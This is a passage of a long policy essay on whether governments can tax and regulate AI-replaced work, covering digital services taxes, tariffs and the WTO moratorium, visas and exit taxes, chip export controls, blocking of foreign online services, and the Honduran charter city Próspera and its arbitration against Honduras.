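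The United States objects that these taxes single out American companies, because few other companies are large enough to owe them. Between 2019 and 2021 it investigated several countries' taxes and prepared tariffs of 25 per cent, then suspended the tariffs while the OECD negotiated a common approach. According to Wossnig, under renewed pressure Canada repealed its tax, India dropped a similar one and Italy agreed to reform its own.

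In 2026 the threats became much larger. In April President Trump threatened Britain with a "big tariff", as Lacey (2026) recounts in *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* for the campaign group Tax Justice UK. In June he threatened French wine and champagne with a 100 per cent tariff. On 26 June he extended the threat to all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals.

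Smaller countries give in because the tariff threatens exports worth far more than the tax raises. Britain's tax raised roughly £700 million in 2023–24, whereas British companies sell goods worth around £60 billion a year to the United States. But the threat is not entirely credible, because a 100 per cent tariff would also hurt American importers. Trump would also need another legal basis, since the Supreme Court struck down many of his earlier tariffs in February, and the law behind the 2019–2021 cases requires an investigation first.

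The European Union has moved towards a tax despite the threats. On 21 November, António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, revived a plan for a digital tax to help pay for the EU's 2028–2034 budget (The Irish Times, *António Costa revives EU digital tax proposal in bid to reach agreement*, 2026). The draft would take 3 per cent of revenue from companies with at least €50 million a year in digital sales in the EU and more than €750 million worldwide (EconoTimes, *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034*, 2026). After the leaders met on 26 November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the tax had "broad support" (The Brussels Times, *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*, 2026).

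Peters (2026), writing in *Digital Services Tax* on behalf of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, had urged the leaders to reject the plan. On 4 December Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called the tax a trivial sum for the technology giants and told leaders not to back down, according to *數位稅*, from the Taiwanese news page 鉅亨網.

EU governments hope to negotiate the details of the tax in 2027, and any of the 27 member states could veto it. The details will determine how much AI the tax covers, since a tax aimed at online advertising would miss the haulage company's supplier. Irwin and colleagues expect retaliation to be much less effective against a group of countries than against one, and the EU's plan will be a good test of this. A threat that worked on Canada may not work on a market of about 450 million people, but it would block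 the tax if it led even one member to use its veto.

### A global tax on AI profits

Countries could avoid these disputes by agreeing to share the right to tax AI companies' profits. In 2023 the OECD published the text of a treaty that would have done this for any multinational with revenue above €20 billion and profits above 10 per cent of revenue. The countries where these companies had customers would have shared the right to tax a quarter of the profit above that 10 per cent, and would have given up their digital services taxes in return.

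Suppose an AI company has €100 billion of revenue and €30 billion of profit. Its profit above 10 per cent of revenue is €20 billion, and a quarter of that is €5 billion. A country with 2 per cent of the company's sales could tax €100 million of it. At a rate of 20 per cent, the country would collect €20 million, which is 1 per cent of the company's €2 billion of sales there. The equivalent on the haulage company's €1 million fee is €10,000, a third of what the 3 per cent digital services tax would raise. An AI company that was still losing money would owe nothing.

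A bolder agreement could let customers' countries tax all of the profit. At the same profit margin, the haulage company's fee would include €300,000 of profit, and a 20 per cent tax would raise €60,000. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a voluntary alternative called the Windfall Clause. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits if these ever became enormous relative to the world economy. Companies might agree while such profits still seem unlikely, but the promise would be hardest to enforce if the profits came.

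The OECD's treaty never came into force because it needed the support of the United States, where many of the companies it covered are based. Governments have since asked the OECD to plan further work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. The European Commission says it still prefers a global solution. A global solution for AI profits would require persuading the American government to let other countries tax some of the most valuable American companies.

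## Can tariffs, visas and export controls govern work done by software?

Even a country with no say over how the world taxes AI profits controls its own border, and people who expect the territorial state to last rely heavily on this fact. They argue that software always depends on something physical. A factory made the chips, a building houses them, the engineers live somewhere and the customer has a bank account. A government may struggle to stop a stream of data, but it can stop a crate of chips, refuse an engineer a visa or forbid a bank to pay the supplier. These tools differ greatly in how much control they give over the work itself, and most governments have only some of them.

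### What a customs officer can charge

A tariff is a tax on goods as they enter a country. Customs officers need to know what the goods are, what they are worth and where they came from, and they can hold a container until the importer pays. A factory that imports a €50,000 welding robot under a 20 per cent tariff pays €10,000 before the robot leaves the port.

The haulage company that replaced its clerks with a foreign AI service sends a scanned invoice abroad and gets back a table of figures, and nothing passes through a port. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026), a report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, lists what officials would have to work out before charging a duty, including what the product is, what it is worth and when it was imported. A monthly subscription may cover thousands of answers, none with its own price. Their origin could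 be Norway, where the servers are, or California, where the engineers are. In practice the government would probably charge a percentage of the bill, so the duty would in effect be a tax on the fee.

Taxing the chips instead doesn't help a country that mainly uses AI. Suppose a company needs €100 million of chips for a data centre that will serve two neighbouring countries, and one of them has a 20 per cent tariff on chips. Building there would cost €20 million more, so the company builds in the other country and sends the AI's output across the border duty-free. The country with the tariff collects no revenue from it and loses the data centre.

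### The end of the moratorium on digital duties

Until this year, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had promised not to put tariffs on data. In 1998 they agreed to "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions", and they renewed the promise about every two years. Members could never enforce it through the WTO's dispute system, as Jose explains, and they never agreed on what counted as an electronic transmission. On the narrowest reading, the promise covered the signal that carries a film but not the film, which has nearly all the value. Indonesia took this view and in 2018 created a customs category for software and other digital goods, though it set the duty at zero.

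The moratorium expired at the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026. India and South Africa had insisted that it end as scheduled but softened their position. Brazil and Türkiye wanted to renew it for two years, the United States wanted nearly five, and they could not agree. Türkiye has since dropped its objection to a temporary extension, but members have still not revived the moratorium, which Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* describes as "currently lapsed". It also lapsed in 1999 and 2003, and members renewed it both times.

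Meanwhile, 67 WTO members are putting into effect an agreement that permanently bans such duties among them, and a coalition of 23 made a similar commitment from 8 May. The 67 have not managed to add their agreement to the WTO's rules. At a July meeting, the United States insisted that it is "not a WTO agreement", according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

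The developing countries that opposed the moratorium had two main reasons. They used to collect duty on imported books and discs that people now download, and customs duties suit governments whose other tax offices are weak. They also wanted to protect young software companies from established foreign ones. Defenders of the moratorium reply that a consumption tax raises money with less damage. That argument is weaker for AI sold to businesses such as the haulage company, which can usually reclaim VAT but could not reclaim a duty.

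Jose does not expect countries to start charging duties soon, partly because the practical problems remain. American pressure is another obstacle. In recent deals with nine trading partners, the United States threatened higher tariffs on goods to obtain promises about digital trade, and several partners agreed never to put duties on electronic transmissions. A tariff on steel or wine can therefore influence how another country treats software without applying to the software itself. Only a country that imports a great deal can use tariffs this way.

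### What American tariffs raised, and what the courts took back

The United States has recently shown how quickly a border tax can bring in money. In 2025, President Trump used a 1977 emergency law to put double-digit tariffs on imports from almost every country. Monthly tariff revenue peaked at more than $31.4 billion that October, according to *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* (Wiseman, 2026).

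On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). The law lets a president "regulate" imports, but the constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and six of the nine justices held that the power to regulate does not necessarily include the power to tax (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*). The government owed importers $166 billion, according to Quartz (2026).

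The administration has been rebuilding the tariffs under a trade law from 1974.

| Legal basis | Tariff | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers law | Double-digit rates on most countries | Struck down in February 2026 |
| Section 122 of the 1974 law | 10% on all countries, for at most 150 days | Expired on 24 July |
| Section 301, over goods made with forced labour | Mostly 10–12.5% on more than 80 countries | Announced on 24 July |
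| Section 301, over excess factory output | 15–35% on about three-fifths of imports | Proposed on 25 November, unlikely before February |

The July tariffs will raise $581 billion over the budget period, about half of what the emergency tariffs would have raised, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Uncertainty Likely To Continue After New Section 301 Tariffs*. The November round would lift the average tariff from 12 per cent to above 14 per cent, roughly where it was before the ruling (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries*).

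In the year to September 2026, the government collected $317.8 billion in duties, 57 per cent more than the year before. It paid $144.6 billion in refunds, leaving $173.2 billion, according to Baranovsky (2026) in *Charted*. In June, refunds exceeded collections by $25.6 billion. Before refunds, monthly collections are still about three times what they were before 2025.

American judges limited these tariffs by making the government refund the money. No importer escaped them by going online. International law has been a much weaker check than the American courts. Brazil asked the WTO on 24 November to set up a panel on American duties on its goods (WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026)), but a losing government can stall a ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has had no judges for years. The United States blocked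 their appointment.

Tariffs would still be a poor replacement for taxes on wages. Burns (2026), in *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years*, puts total federal receipts at $5.40 trillion, so customs duties supplied about 3 per cent of them after refunds and 6 per cent before. Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) reports that the November plan also proposes exemptions for chips and other high-tech goods from Taiwan and South Korea, because American data centres need them. So even a government that favours tariffs has chosen not to use them fully on AI hardware, which customs officers can inspect.

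### Visas, and importing the work without the worker

A visa lets a government control who may live and work in its territory. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new H-1B visas for skilled workers coming from abroad. Employers had previously paid a few thousand dollars. A federal judge upheld the fee that December, ruling that immigration law gives presidents wide power to restrict entry. The US Chamber of Commerce appealed. Foreign students already in the United States could generally switch to the visa without their employer paying the fee.

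Suppose an American company wants to bring an engineer from Bengaluru to its Seattle office at $150,000 a year. The visa fee adds about $33,000 a year over a three-year visa. The company can avoid the fee by letting her do the same job from Bengaluru, probably for a lower salary, and it pays no tariff on her code.

The government may then end up worse off. In Seattle, she and her employer would have paid roughly $48,000 a year in federal income and payroll taxes, or $144,000 over three years, assuming she is single and has no other income. If every employer either pays the fee or moves the job abroad, the government comes out ahead only when at least 59 per cent pay. This calculation leaves out companies that hire an American instead, which was the fee's stated purpose.

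The best evidence that companies move jobs abroad comes from an earlier restriction, the 2004 cut in the yearly limit on new H-1B visas from 195,000 to 65,000. In some later years, applications so far exceeded the limit that the government handed out visas by lottery. Britta Glennon, an economist at the Wharton School, compared multinationals that depended heavily on the visas with those that did not, and found that the dependent ones hired more people in their foreign offices, especially in India, China and Canada. The most international companies hired nearly one extra worker abroad for every visa the government refused them. Small companies without a foreign office have a harder time hiring abroad, and Glennon's data come from before remote work was common.

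AI removes the remaining link with immigration policy. If the Seattle company gives the engineer's work to a model, there is no visa applicant to admit or refuse.

Governments can still act on the employer. Under the 2025 American tax law, companies can deduct the cost of developing software at home immediately, but must spread the deduction for developing it abroad over fifteen years. A bill that Senator Bernie Moreno introduced in September 2025 would also impose a 25 per cent tax on companies' payments for outsourced foreign work. The government can apply both measures through the accounts of companies inside the country, without checks at the border.

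### Charging people who leave, and courting people who arrive

Few rich people move abroad when taxes rise, but some countries tax those who do. When a wealthy American gives up citizenship, the government taxes her as if she had sold everything she owned the day before. The rule applies to people worth at least $2 million or with high recent tax bills, and in 2025 it exempted the first $890,000 of gains. A founder whose shares have gained $20 million would owe about $4.5 million at the top federal rate of 23.8 per cent.

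In the terms of *The Sovereign Individual*, an exit tax raises C, the cost of leaving, but by less than the amount billed, because the founder would have owed most of that money anyway when she sold the shares. It lets the country tax gains people made before they left, but not what they earn later in their new home. A founder who moves before her company is worth anything owes almost nothing, like the drug company that sold its patent while the trials were still running.

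The United States also taxes its citizens wherever they live, which hardly any other country does (Eritrea is the usual example). An American consultant who moves to Dubai and earns $400,000 pays no income tax there, but she can exclude only about $130,000 of her salary from American tax. If she moved to France, she could subtract her French tax from her American bill and might owe the United States nothing. To leave the American tax system, she has to renounce her citizenship and possibly pay the exit tax. Davidson and Rees-Mogg's advice to shop around for a government is therefore least useful to Americans, including most of the book's best-known admirers.

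A smaller country would find this hard to copy. The United States can make foreign banks report on its citizens because those banks need access to American markets. Few people want to give up an American passport, either. If Portugal taxed its citizens abroad in the same way, many of them could become citizens of another EU country and keep their right to live in Portugal.

States also compete for mobile workers and rich migrants. Dozens of countries have created visas for "digital nomads", who live in one country and work online for employers or clients in another. Applicants usually have to prove a minimum income and may not take local jobs. Italy lets rich newcomers pay a fixed annual tax on all their foreign income. On the day President Trump announced the H-1B fee, he also created a "gold card" that offers residence in return for a $1 million gift to the government.

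Popular destinations seem able to charge more and still find takers, which suggests that this competition is less fierce than *The Sovereign Individual* predicted. Italy's price rose from €100,000 in 2017 to €200,000 in 2024 and €300,000 in 2026. In April 2025, Spain stopped giving residence to property buyers, and the EU's highest court ruled that Malta could not sell citizenship. States can also refuse or withdraw nomad visas.

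### How well have chip controls held?

Export controls work in the other direction, by stopping goods from leaving. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The 2023 version of the rules gives each chip a score:

score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation.

A chip with a score of 4,800 or more needs a licence. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 4,992, just above the threshold. The H100, its successor, scores about 15,800.

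Most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan, where American law does not normally apply. But the United States claims authority over foreign products made with American software or equipment, and practically every advanced chip factory uses both. A factory that ignored the rule could lose its supply of them. At American urging, the Netherlands has also never allowed ASML to sell China the machines needed to print the most advanced chips.

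Companies designed chips to get around the rules almost at once. The first version also set a threshold for how fast chips exchange data, so Nvidia made a chip for China, the H800, that calculated as fast as the H100 but communicated more slowly. DeepSeek trained one of its best-known models on H800s. After the 2023 rules covered that chip, Nvidia brought out the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but has plenty of memory and is good at running trained models.

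Smuggling also gets chips past export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand controlled chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the scale of the smuggling. Chips are valuable, easy to resell, and small enough to hide more easily than most machinery.

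A Chinese company may not need to import restricted chips, because it can rent them in a Malaysian data centre and send its work there over the internet. Export controls, like tariffs, are applied at customs posts, but renting out computing power is a service and doesn't pass through customs. The US House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to let the government control such remote access.

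The American government has loosened the controls too. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which scores more than three times the threshold for requiring a licence, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government arranged to collect its share as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan. It began considering sales case by case in January 2026.

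Even so, the controls seem to have kept China short of AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, whereas Nvidia sells millions. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but he also warned that China was catching up quickly.

Huawei might have trailed Nvidia even without controls, but the restrictions on chip-making machines are the most likely reason Chinese factories have not made up the shortfall. The controls have held back Chinese software less. The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. Many are free to download, and customs officers cannot recall a model once someone has published it.

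Chip controls give a few governments real power over who can build and run AI on a huge scale, but they don't give Kenya any say over the AI that a Nairobi law firm uses.

### Who controls the customers?

Almost every government has power over the customers in its territory. In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu used this point to dispute the idea that the internet had escaped national law. Their central argument was that a government rarely needs to reach a foreign company directly, because the company depends on people and businesses that the government can reach. Internet providers carry its traffic, banks handle its payments, search engines lead users to it, and it may have staff or property in the country.

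Their main example began in 2000, when a French court ordered the American company Yahoo to stop people in France from seeing auctions of Nazi memorabilia, which French law bans. Yahoo replied that it could not tell where its visitors were. Three experts told the court that Yahoo could identify about 70 per cent of French visitors from their internet addresses, and about 90 per cent if it also asked visitors where they were. Yahoo, which had a subsidiary in France, soon removed the items from its auctions altogether.

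Ten per cent of visitors would still have got through. Goldsmith and Wu did not think this mattered much, because law generally works by making something expensive or inconvenient. Shops can stay open even though some people shoplift, for example.

David Post, another law professor, had already objected to Goldsmith's earlier writing. He argued that if every country may regulate any website its residents can open, a small publisher is subject to nearly two hundred legal systems, most of them unfamiliar to it. Goldsmith answered that a country can enforce its law only against someone with assets or business there. That reduces the problem for the publisher, but it also means the law has the least effect on suppliers that have neither.

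#### Offices, banks and fines

Governments have responded by making sure that suppliers have something to lose. Brazil requires large platforms to have a legal representative in the country. In August 2024 the social network X closed its Brazilian office rather than obey court orders to block certain accounts, and a Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block the whole site. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of the satellite company Starlink, which Elon Musk also controls, and took money from them towards X's fines. X then appointed a representative, blocked the accounts and paid about $5 million in fines, and the site returned in October. Many people thought the judge had gone too far, especially in making one company pay another's debts, but the case leaves little doubt that he had the power to do so.

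Payment controls can work on a company with no local office. In 2006 the United States forbade banks and card companies to handle payments for illegal online gambling. PartyGaming, a poker company based in Gibraltar, stopped taking bets from Americans, and its shares lost more than half their value in a day. Some gamblers found other ways to pay smaller and less reputable sites.

The European Union's AI Act applies to a foreign company if people use its system's output in the EU. Foreign companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU must also appoint a representative there, though some free models are exempt. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, which would be €1.5 billion for an AI company with €50 billion in revenue.

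A €1.5 billion fine is a credible threat only from a large market. If the company makes 20 per cent of its sales in the EU at a profit margin of 20 per cent, it earns €2 billion a year there and would rather pay than leave. In a country with 1 per cent of its sales, it earns only €100 million a year at the same margin, so the fine would drive it out. A small country has to ask for less or act together with others.

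#### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

A case from January 2026 suggests that middle-sized countries can still win concessions from foreign software companies. Users of Grok, the chatbot built into X, had been making sexualised pictures of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia the next day, while regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations. Within a week, X said it would stop users from generating pictures of real people in revealing clothes in countries where this is illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February.

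Anyone with a VPN, software that makes a connection seem to come from another country, could have got round the blocks, but X still gave in. It is hard to say how much this was due to Indonesia and Malaysia and how much to simultaneous threats from larger markets. X's remedy is very close to what Goldsmith and Wu described, since the same model now behaves differently depending on the law where the user is.

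Blocking should work better for AI that replaces workers than for AI that entertains people. A teenager may use a VPN to reach a banned chatbot, but a haulage company is unlikely to run its customs forms through an illegal service to save a little money. The company has to satisfy auditors and insurers and keep its licence, and it needs an invoice to deduct the cost of the service from its taxable profits.

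The difficult case is again a free model on the customer's own computer, where the government has to regulate the work directly. Illinois did this for one profession in August 2025, when it banned offering therapy by AI and limited how licensed therapists may use it, with fines of up to $10,000. The law applies wherever the model runs, because it regulates the service offered to people in Illinois. It is fairly easy to enforce against a clinic. It does not restrict people who talk to a model alone at home, and policing them would require surveillance that few voters would accept.

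## What happened when charter cities were tried?

A government can regulate almost anything people do on its territory, whatever software they use, so some people who want different rules have asked a state for territory where those rules can apply. A charter city is a new city with its own laws and administration, created by agreement with a host state. Samuel Hammond expects many American cities to become company towns after 2040, and Honduras has already tried something close to one.

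### Paul Romer's proposal

The American economist Paul Romer, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on growth, proposed charter cities in a TED talk in 2009. He showed a photograph of students in Guinea doing homework under airport lights because they had no electricity at home. He said the government kept the price of electricity so low that the power company lost money on every customer and had no reason to connect more. He argued that bad rules like this last because those who gain from them can block reform.

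A new city would avoid that fight. The host country would set aside a large, empty site and agree a charter with a trusted foreign government, the guarantor, which would enforce the rules. People and companies would move in if they liked the terms. The site had to be empty so that the new rules would apply only to those who chose them. Romer suggested that Canada might run such a city at Guantánamo Bay if the United States gave up its base there and Cuba agreed.

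A charter city needs a guarantor because a host government cannot easily bind its successors. Suppose a factory costs $100 million and earns $15 million a year, and the host promises to tax the profit at 10 per cent, so the investor expects to keep $13.5 million. Once the factory is built, the next government can raise the rate to 60 per cent, and the owner will still keep it open, because $6 million a year is better than nothing. An investor who expects this won't build. In the terms of *The Sovereign Individual*, the cost of leaving is close to zero before construction and very high afterwards.

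Critics called charter cities colonialism. Romer replied that colonial powers took territory by force, whereas a host country would agree to a charter city and people would choose to live there. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since a president can agree to a city that most voters oppose. Romer had discussed the idea with Marc Ravalomanana, the president of Madagascar, who lost power in March 2009 after protests. One of the protesters' grievances was a plan to lease a vast area of farmland to the South Korean company Daewoo.

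The world has more than 5,000 special economic zones, which are easily confused with charter cities. Most are industrial estates where the government charges less tax and customs duty but keeps its own courts and police. Privately governed cities are at the other extreme, with a company that writes most of the rules and hopes to make a profit. Praxis and the Network School differ from both because they start with an online community. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is mainly a privately governed city.

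| | Ordinary special economic zone | Romer's charter city | Próspera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Host government | Host and guarantor, in the charter | Mostly the company, subject to a national committee's veto |
| Who settles disputes | National courts | Courts backed by the guarantor | Mostly private arbitrators |
| What protects investors if the host changes its mind | National law | The foreign government | A contract and investment treaties |

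### The lesson of Hong Kong and Shenzhen

Romer's main example was Hong Kong, where Britain enforced the rules and huge numbers of people from mainland China chose to settle. In 1980 China's leaders made Shenzhen, just across the border, a special economic zone open to foreign investors and exempt from much central planning. The area then had a few hundred thousand people and now has almost 18 million. Both cities are good evidence that people from the same country can become much richer under different rules.

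Hong Kong and Shenzhen both had a strong state behind them. Britain had taken Hong Kong in a war. Shenzhen had no foreign guarantor, and the Communist Party appointed its officials. In December 1987, the city auctioned the right to use a plot of land, which the Chinese constitution forbade. The government in Beijing amended the constitution a few months later to allow this. Shenzhen could experiment because that government, which could have closed it down, wanted it to succeed.

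Shenzhen's location also helped, because it could draw on Hong Kong's money, managers and port. Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong used satellite images of night-time light to study 346 zones in 22 emerging countries. They found that growth was hard to sustain and zones did better near large markets and existing industry.

Hong Kong also shows how little a guarantor can do against a strong host. In a 1984 treaty, China promised Britain that the city would keep its own system for fifty years after the 1997 handover. When Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020, Britain called it a breach of the treaty but could not reverse it, and instead offered many of Hong Kong's residents a route to British citizenship.

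### How Honduras created its zones

Honduras came closer than any other country to trying Romer's plan. Its Congress created "special development regions" in 2011, and Romer agreed to chair a commission to oversee them. He withdrew in September 2012 after the government signed a deal with private developers without telling him. The Supreme Court struck down the law the following month.

Congress removed four of the five judges on the court's constitutional chamber that December, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article that strongly opposes the zones. In 2013 Congress amended the constitution and passed a new law for "employment and economic development zones" (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials). The new law did not include a foreign government as guarantor.

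Under the Congreso Nacional de Honduras' *Ley Orgánica de las Zonas de Empleo y Desarrollo Económico (ZEDE)* (2013), the zones remained an inalienable part of Honduras. The national government kept control of defence, foreign relations, elections and passports, but a zone could do most of what a state does. It could set and collect its own taxes, though it could not ask the national government for operating money. It had its own police, prosecutors and prisons. Its courts could follow the English common-law tradition, and most contract and property disputes went to compulsory arbitration unless both sides agreed to go to court.

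A technical secretary, who had to be Honduran by birth, issued each zone's rules. A 21-member committee appointed by the country's president could reject them. Residents nominated the secretary in populated areas, but the zone's promoters did so in thinly populated ones.

### What Próspera sold

Erick Brimen, a former investment banker, and his partners set up the company Honduras Próspera in Delaware in 2017. According to ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025), the company applied for a zone on 29 December 2017 and the committee approved it the same day. By then the company had secured rights to buy 188 acres on Roatán, and it later expanded to the mainland port of La Ceiba.

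The company planned to make money by charging residents a fee for what Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), its main written argument in the arbitration, calls "governance-as-a-service", and by developing and selling land. The land would become more valuable if its rules attracted people. The company offered tax incentives and let businesses choose which country's regulations to follow or propose their own, which appealed to clinics offering treatments that American regulators had not approved.

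In March 2021 Honduras Próspera signed an agreement with the zone's own technical secretary that was supposed to protect Honduras Próspera from changes in the law. Honduras argues that the agreement does not bind the country. According to ICSID's summary, the protections last until January 2064 or ten years after Honduras repeals the zone law, whichever comes first.

### Repeal, and a ruling that reached back to 2013

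Xiomara Castro campaigned against the zones and won the presidency in November 2021. In April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the zone law and to remove the zones from the constitution, but that amendment needed a second two-thirds vote in the next session and never took effect. On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the whole legal framework had been unconstitutional from the start.

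Honduras Próspera argues that Castro's government had packed the court with its allies, and that the court admitted it had never made such a ruling retroactive. The company also points out that the Supreme Court had upheld the zones three times. But the first of those rulings, in 2014, came after Congress had removed the judges who objected to the earlier zones. So neither side can credibly claim that independent Honduran judges ruled in its favour.

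The company cites a poll in which only 3 per cent of Castro's voters named the zones as a main reason for their choice. This is weak evidence that Hondurans accepted the zones, because people can oppose a policy and still choose a president for other reasons.

Próspera has kept operating despite the repeal and the court ruling. Police entered its property in 2024, but Próspera says the government did not go as far as closing it.

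### The arbitration

In December 2022, Honduras Próspera and two related American companies took Honduras to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's arbitration body. They filed under CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement between the United States, five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. It lets an investor who thinks a government has broken its promises claim compensation before three arbitrators, without going through that country's courts.

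Honduras objected that the companies should have gone to its own courts first, as its 1988 law on joining ICSID required. The tribunal rejected this in February 2025. CAFTA-DR makes investors give up any local court case before they start arbitration, and the tribunal thought a country could not also require them to go to court first. Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* points out that an investor could meet both requirements by going to court for a while and then dropping the case within the treaty's three-year deadline. The tribunal added that going to court would have been futile anyway because of the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling.

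The companies say that Honduras promised them stable rules for at least fifty years. Their claim depends on Honduras's treaty with Kuwait, which guarantees Kuwaiti investors fifty years of stability for the zones. Under CAFTA-DR, Honduras must treat American investors as well as it treats any other country's investors, and the companies argue that this entitles them to the Kuwaiti terms. The tribunal has not yet decided this question.

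#### How much the companies are claiming

Some reports put the claim at about $10.8 billion and others at about $1.6 billion. The higher figure dates from 2022, when the companies started the case. In their full argument of October 2025, they ask for $1.63 billion in damages. They calculate this by comparing two values for their business:

$1.69 billion if Honduras had kept its promises − $0.06 billion now = $1.63 billion.

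They also ask for $1 million for harassment and damage to their reputation, plus legal costs. Instead of awarding the $1.63 billion, the tribunal could order Honduras to restore their rights and pay for losses in the meantime.

The 2025 document still contains a figure close to the old one, which is probably one source of the confusion. The companies' experts value the business plan at an average of $10.6 billion if the companies had been able to carry it out. The companies are claiming less than a sixth of that, presumably to allow for the risk that the plan would have failed anyway.

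The claim is still almost ten times the $166 million that Honduras Próspera says it raised, because most of the claim is for profits the companies expected to make. It equals about 4 per cent of Honduras's annual output. If Honduras pays late, the companies want interest at 4 percentage points above an American overnight rate. If the overnight rate were 4 per cent, the debt would grow by about $130 million in the first year.

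### A friendlier government and a treason complaint

Castro's government left ICSID in August 2024, but the case continued because the companies had already filed it. Her successor, Nasry Asfura, whose party created the zones, signed the ICSID convention again on 6 March 2026, saying that it "does not weaken the country; it strengthens it", according to ICSID (2026). Honduras rejoined on 16 August in the hope of attracting foreign investment (El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026)).

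Próspera's legal position remains insecure despite the change of government. In September 2026, Próspera swore in its own "civil prosecutor". The state attorney, Dagoberto Aspra, at first considered talks (Lopez, 2026, *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*). He then filed a criminal complaint against two people connected with the zone for treason and usurping public functions. He argued that no appointment made under an unconstitutional law could be valid (Quintero, 2026, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*). Public prosecutors have to decide whether to bring charges.

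Próspera responded on 22 September by proposing talks with the state attorney and other institutions (El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026)). The National Anti-Corruption Council had called for a similar dialogue a few days earlier, saying the court's ruling was only a starting point (Sarmiento's *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE* (2026)). The arbitrators planned to visit Roatán and La Ceiba in October to see what the companies had built.

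In late October, Tercera Información described a renewed push for private zones and protests against it. A new zone law would face a serious obstacle because the 2024 ruling covered both the earlier law and the constitutional articles that allowed the zones.

### How much of a city did anyone build?

Most of the figures for Próspera come from the company Honduras Próspera, which has a claim for damages to support. It says the zone has created thousands of jobs and that 40 per cent of the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock depends on the zone. It also says it brought the village running water and English classes. The law required 90 per cent of the zone's workers to be Honduran.

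"Thousands of jobs" could include a builder who worked there for three months in 2021, so it doesn't show how many people work there now. Reliable numbers for residents are even harder to find, and many of the people who signed up are "e-residents" who live elsewhere. The company aimed to raise $500 million by 2025 and raised about a third of that. It blames the repeal, which very probably did frighten investors away, but the project was already four years old when Castro won the election and was still very small.

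Próspera therefore provides little evidence on whether Romer was right that good rules can make a poor place rich, because it lacked the foreign guarantor he proposed and the host state turned against it almost as soon as it opened. It is much better evidence on whether private investors can rely on a weak state's promise to leave them alone for fifty years.

### Freedom cities in the United States

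In March 2023, while campaigning for president, Donald Trump proposed a contest to charter up to ten "freedom cities" on undeveloped federal land. After he won, the Freedom Cities Coalition, a lobby group with links to Próspera, pressed for a law exempting such cities from many federal regulations. Supporters hoped companies could then test new drugs or build nuclear reactors more quickly.

By late 2026 no freedom city appears to have received a charter. The federal government owns more than a quarter of US land, but much of it is dry, mountainous or far from jobs. A president can make some of this land available, but only Congress can exempt a city from federal laws on medicines or clean air, and state law usually applies on federal land too. In March 2025 the administration set up a task force to find federal land for housing, but residents there would live under ordinary law.

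SpaceX got its own town by a more conventional route. In May 2025, the residents around its launch site in Texas, most of them SpaceX employees or their relatives, voted to become the city of Starbase. The city can control building and local roads, but it must follow Texas and US law like any other city in the state.

### Who has power over whom?

Próspera's investors wanted to escape bad government, but the project depends on many governments, which makes it a poor model for replacing states. The Honduran Congress created the zone, and Delaware registered the company. Its arbitration claim against Honduras depends on a treaty that the United States negotiated, and partly on one that Honduras signed with Kuwait. If it wins, courts in more than 150 ICSID member states will have to recognise the award.

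The same treaties give investors power over a weak state. If Honduras thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of losing the $1.63 billion claim, its expected loss is about $490 million, roughly three times what the company says it raised. Honduras therefore has good reason to settle or to let the zone continue. A country can refuse to pay, but creditors can then pursue some of its property abroad, and lenders may charge it more. A claim of that size would have little effect on the policy of the United States, which produces that much output in about half an hour.

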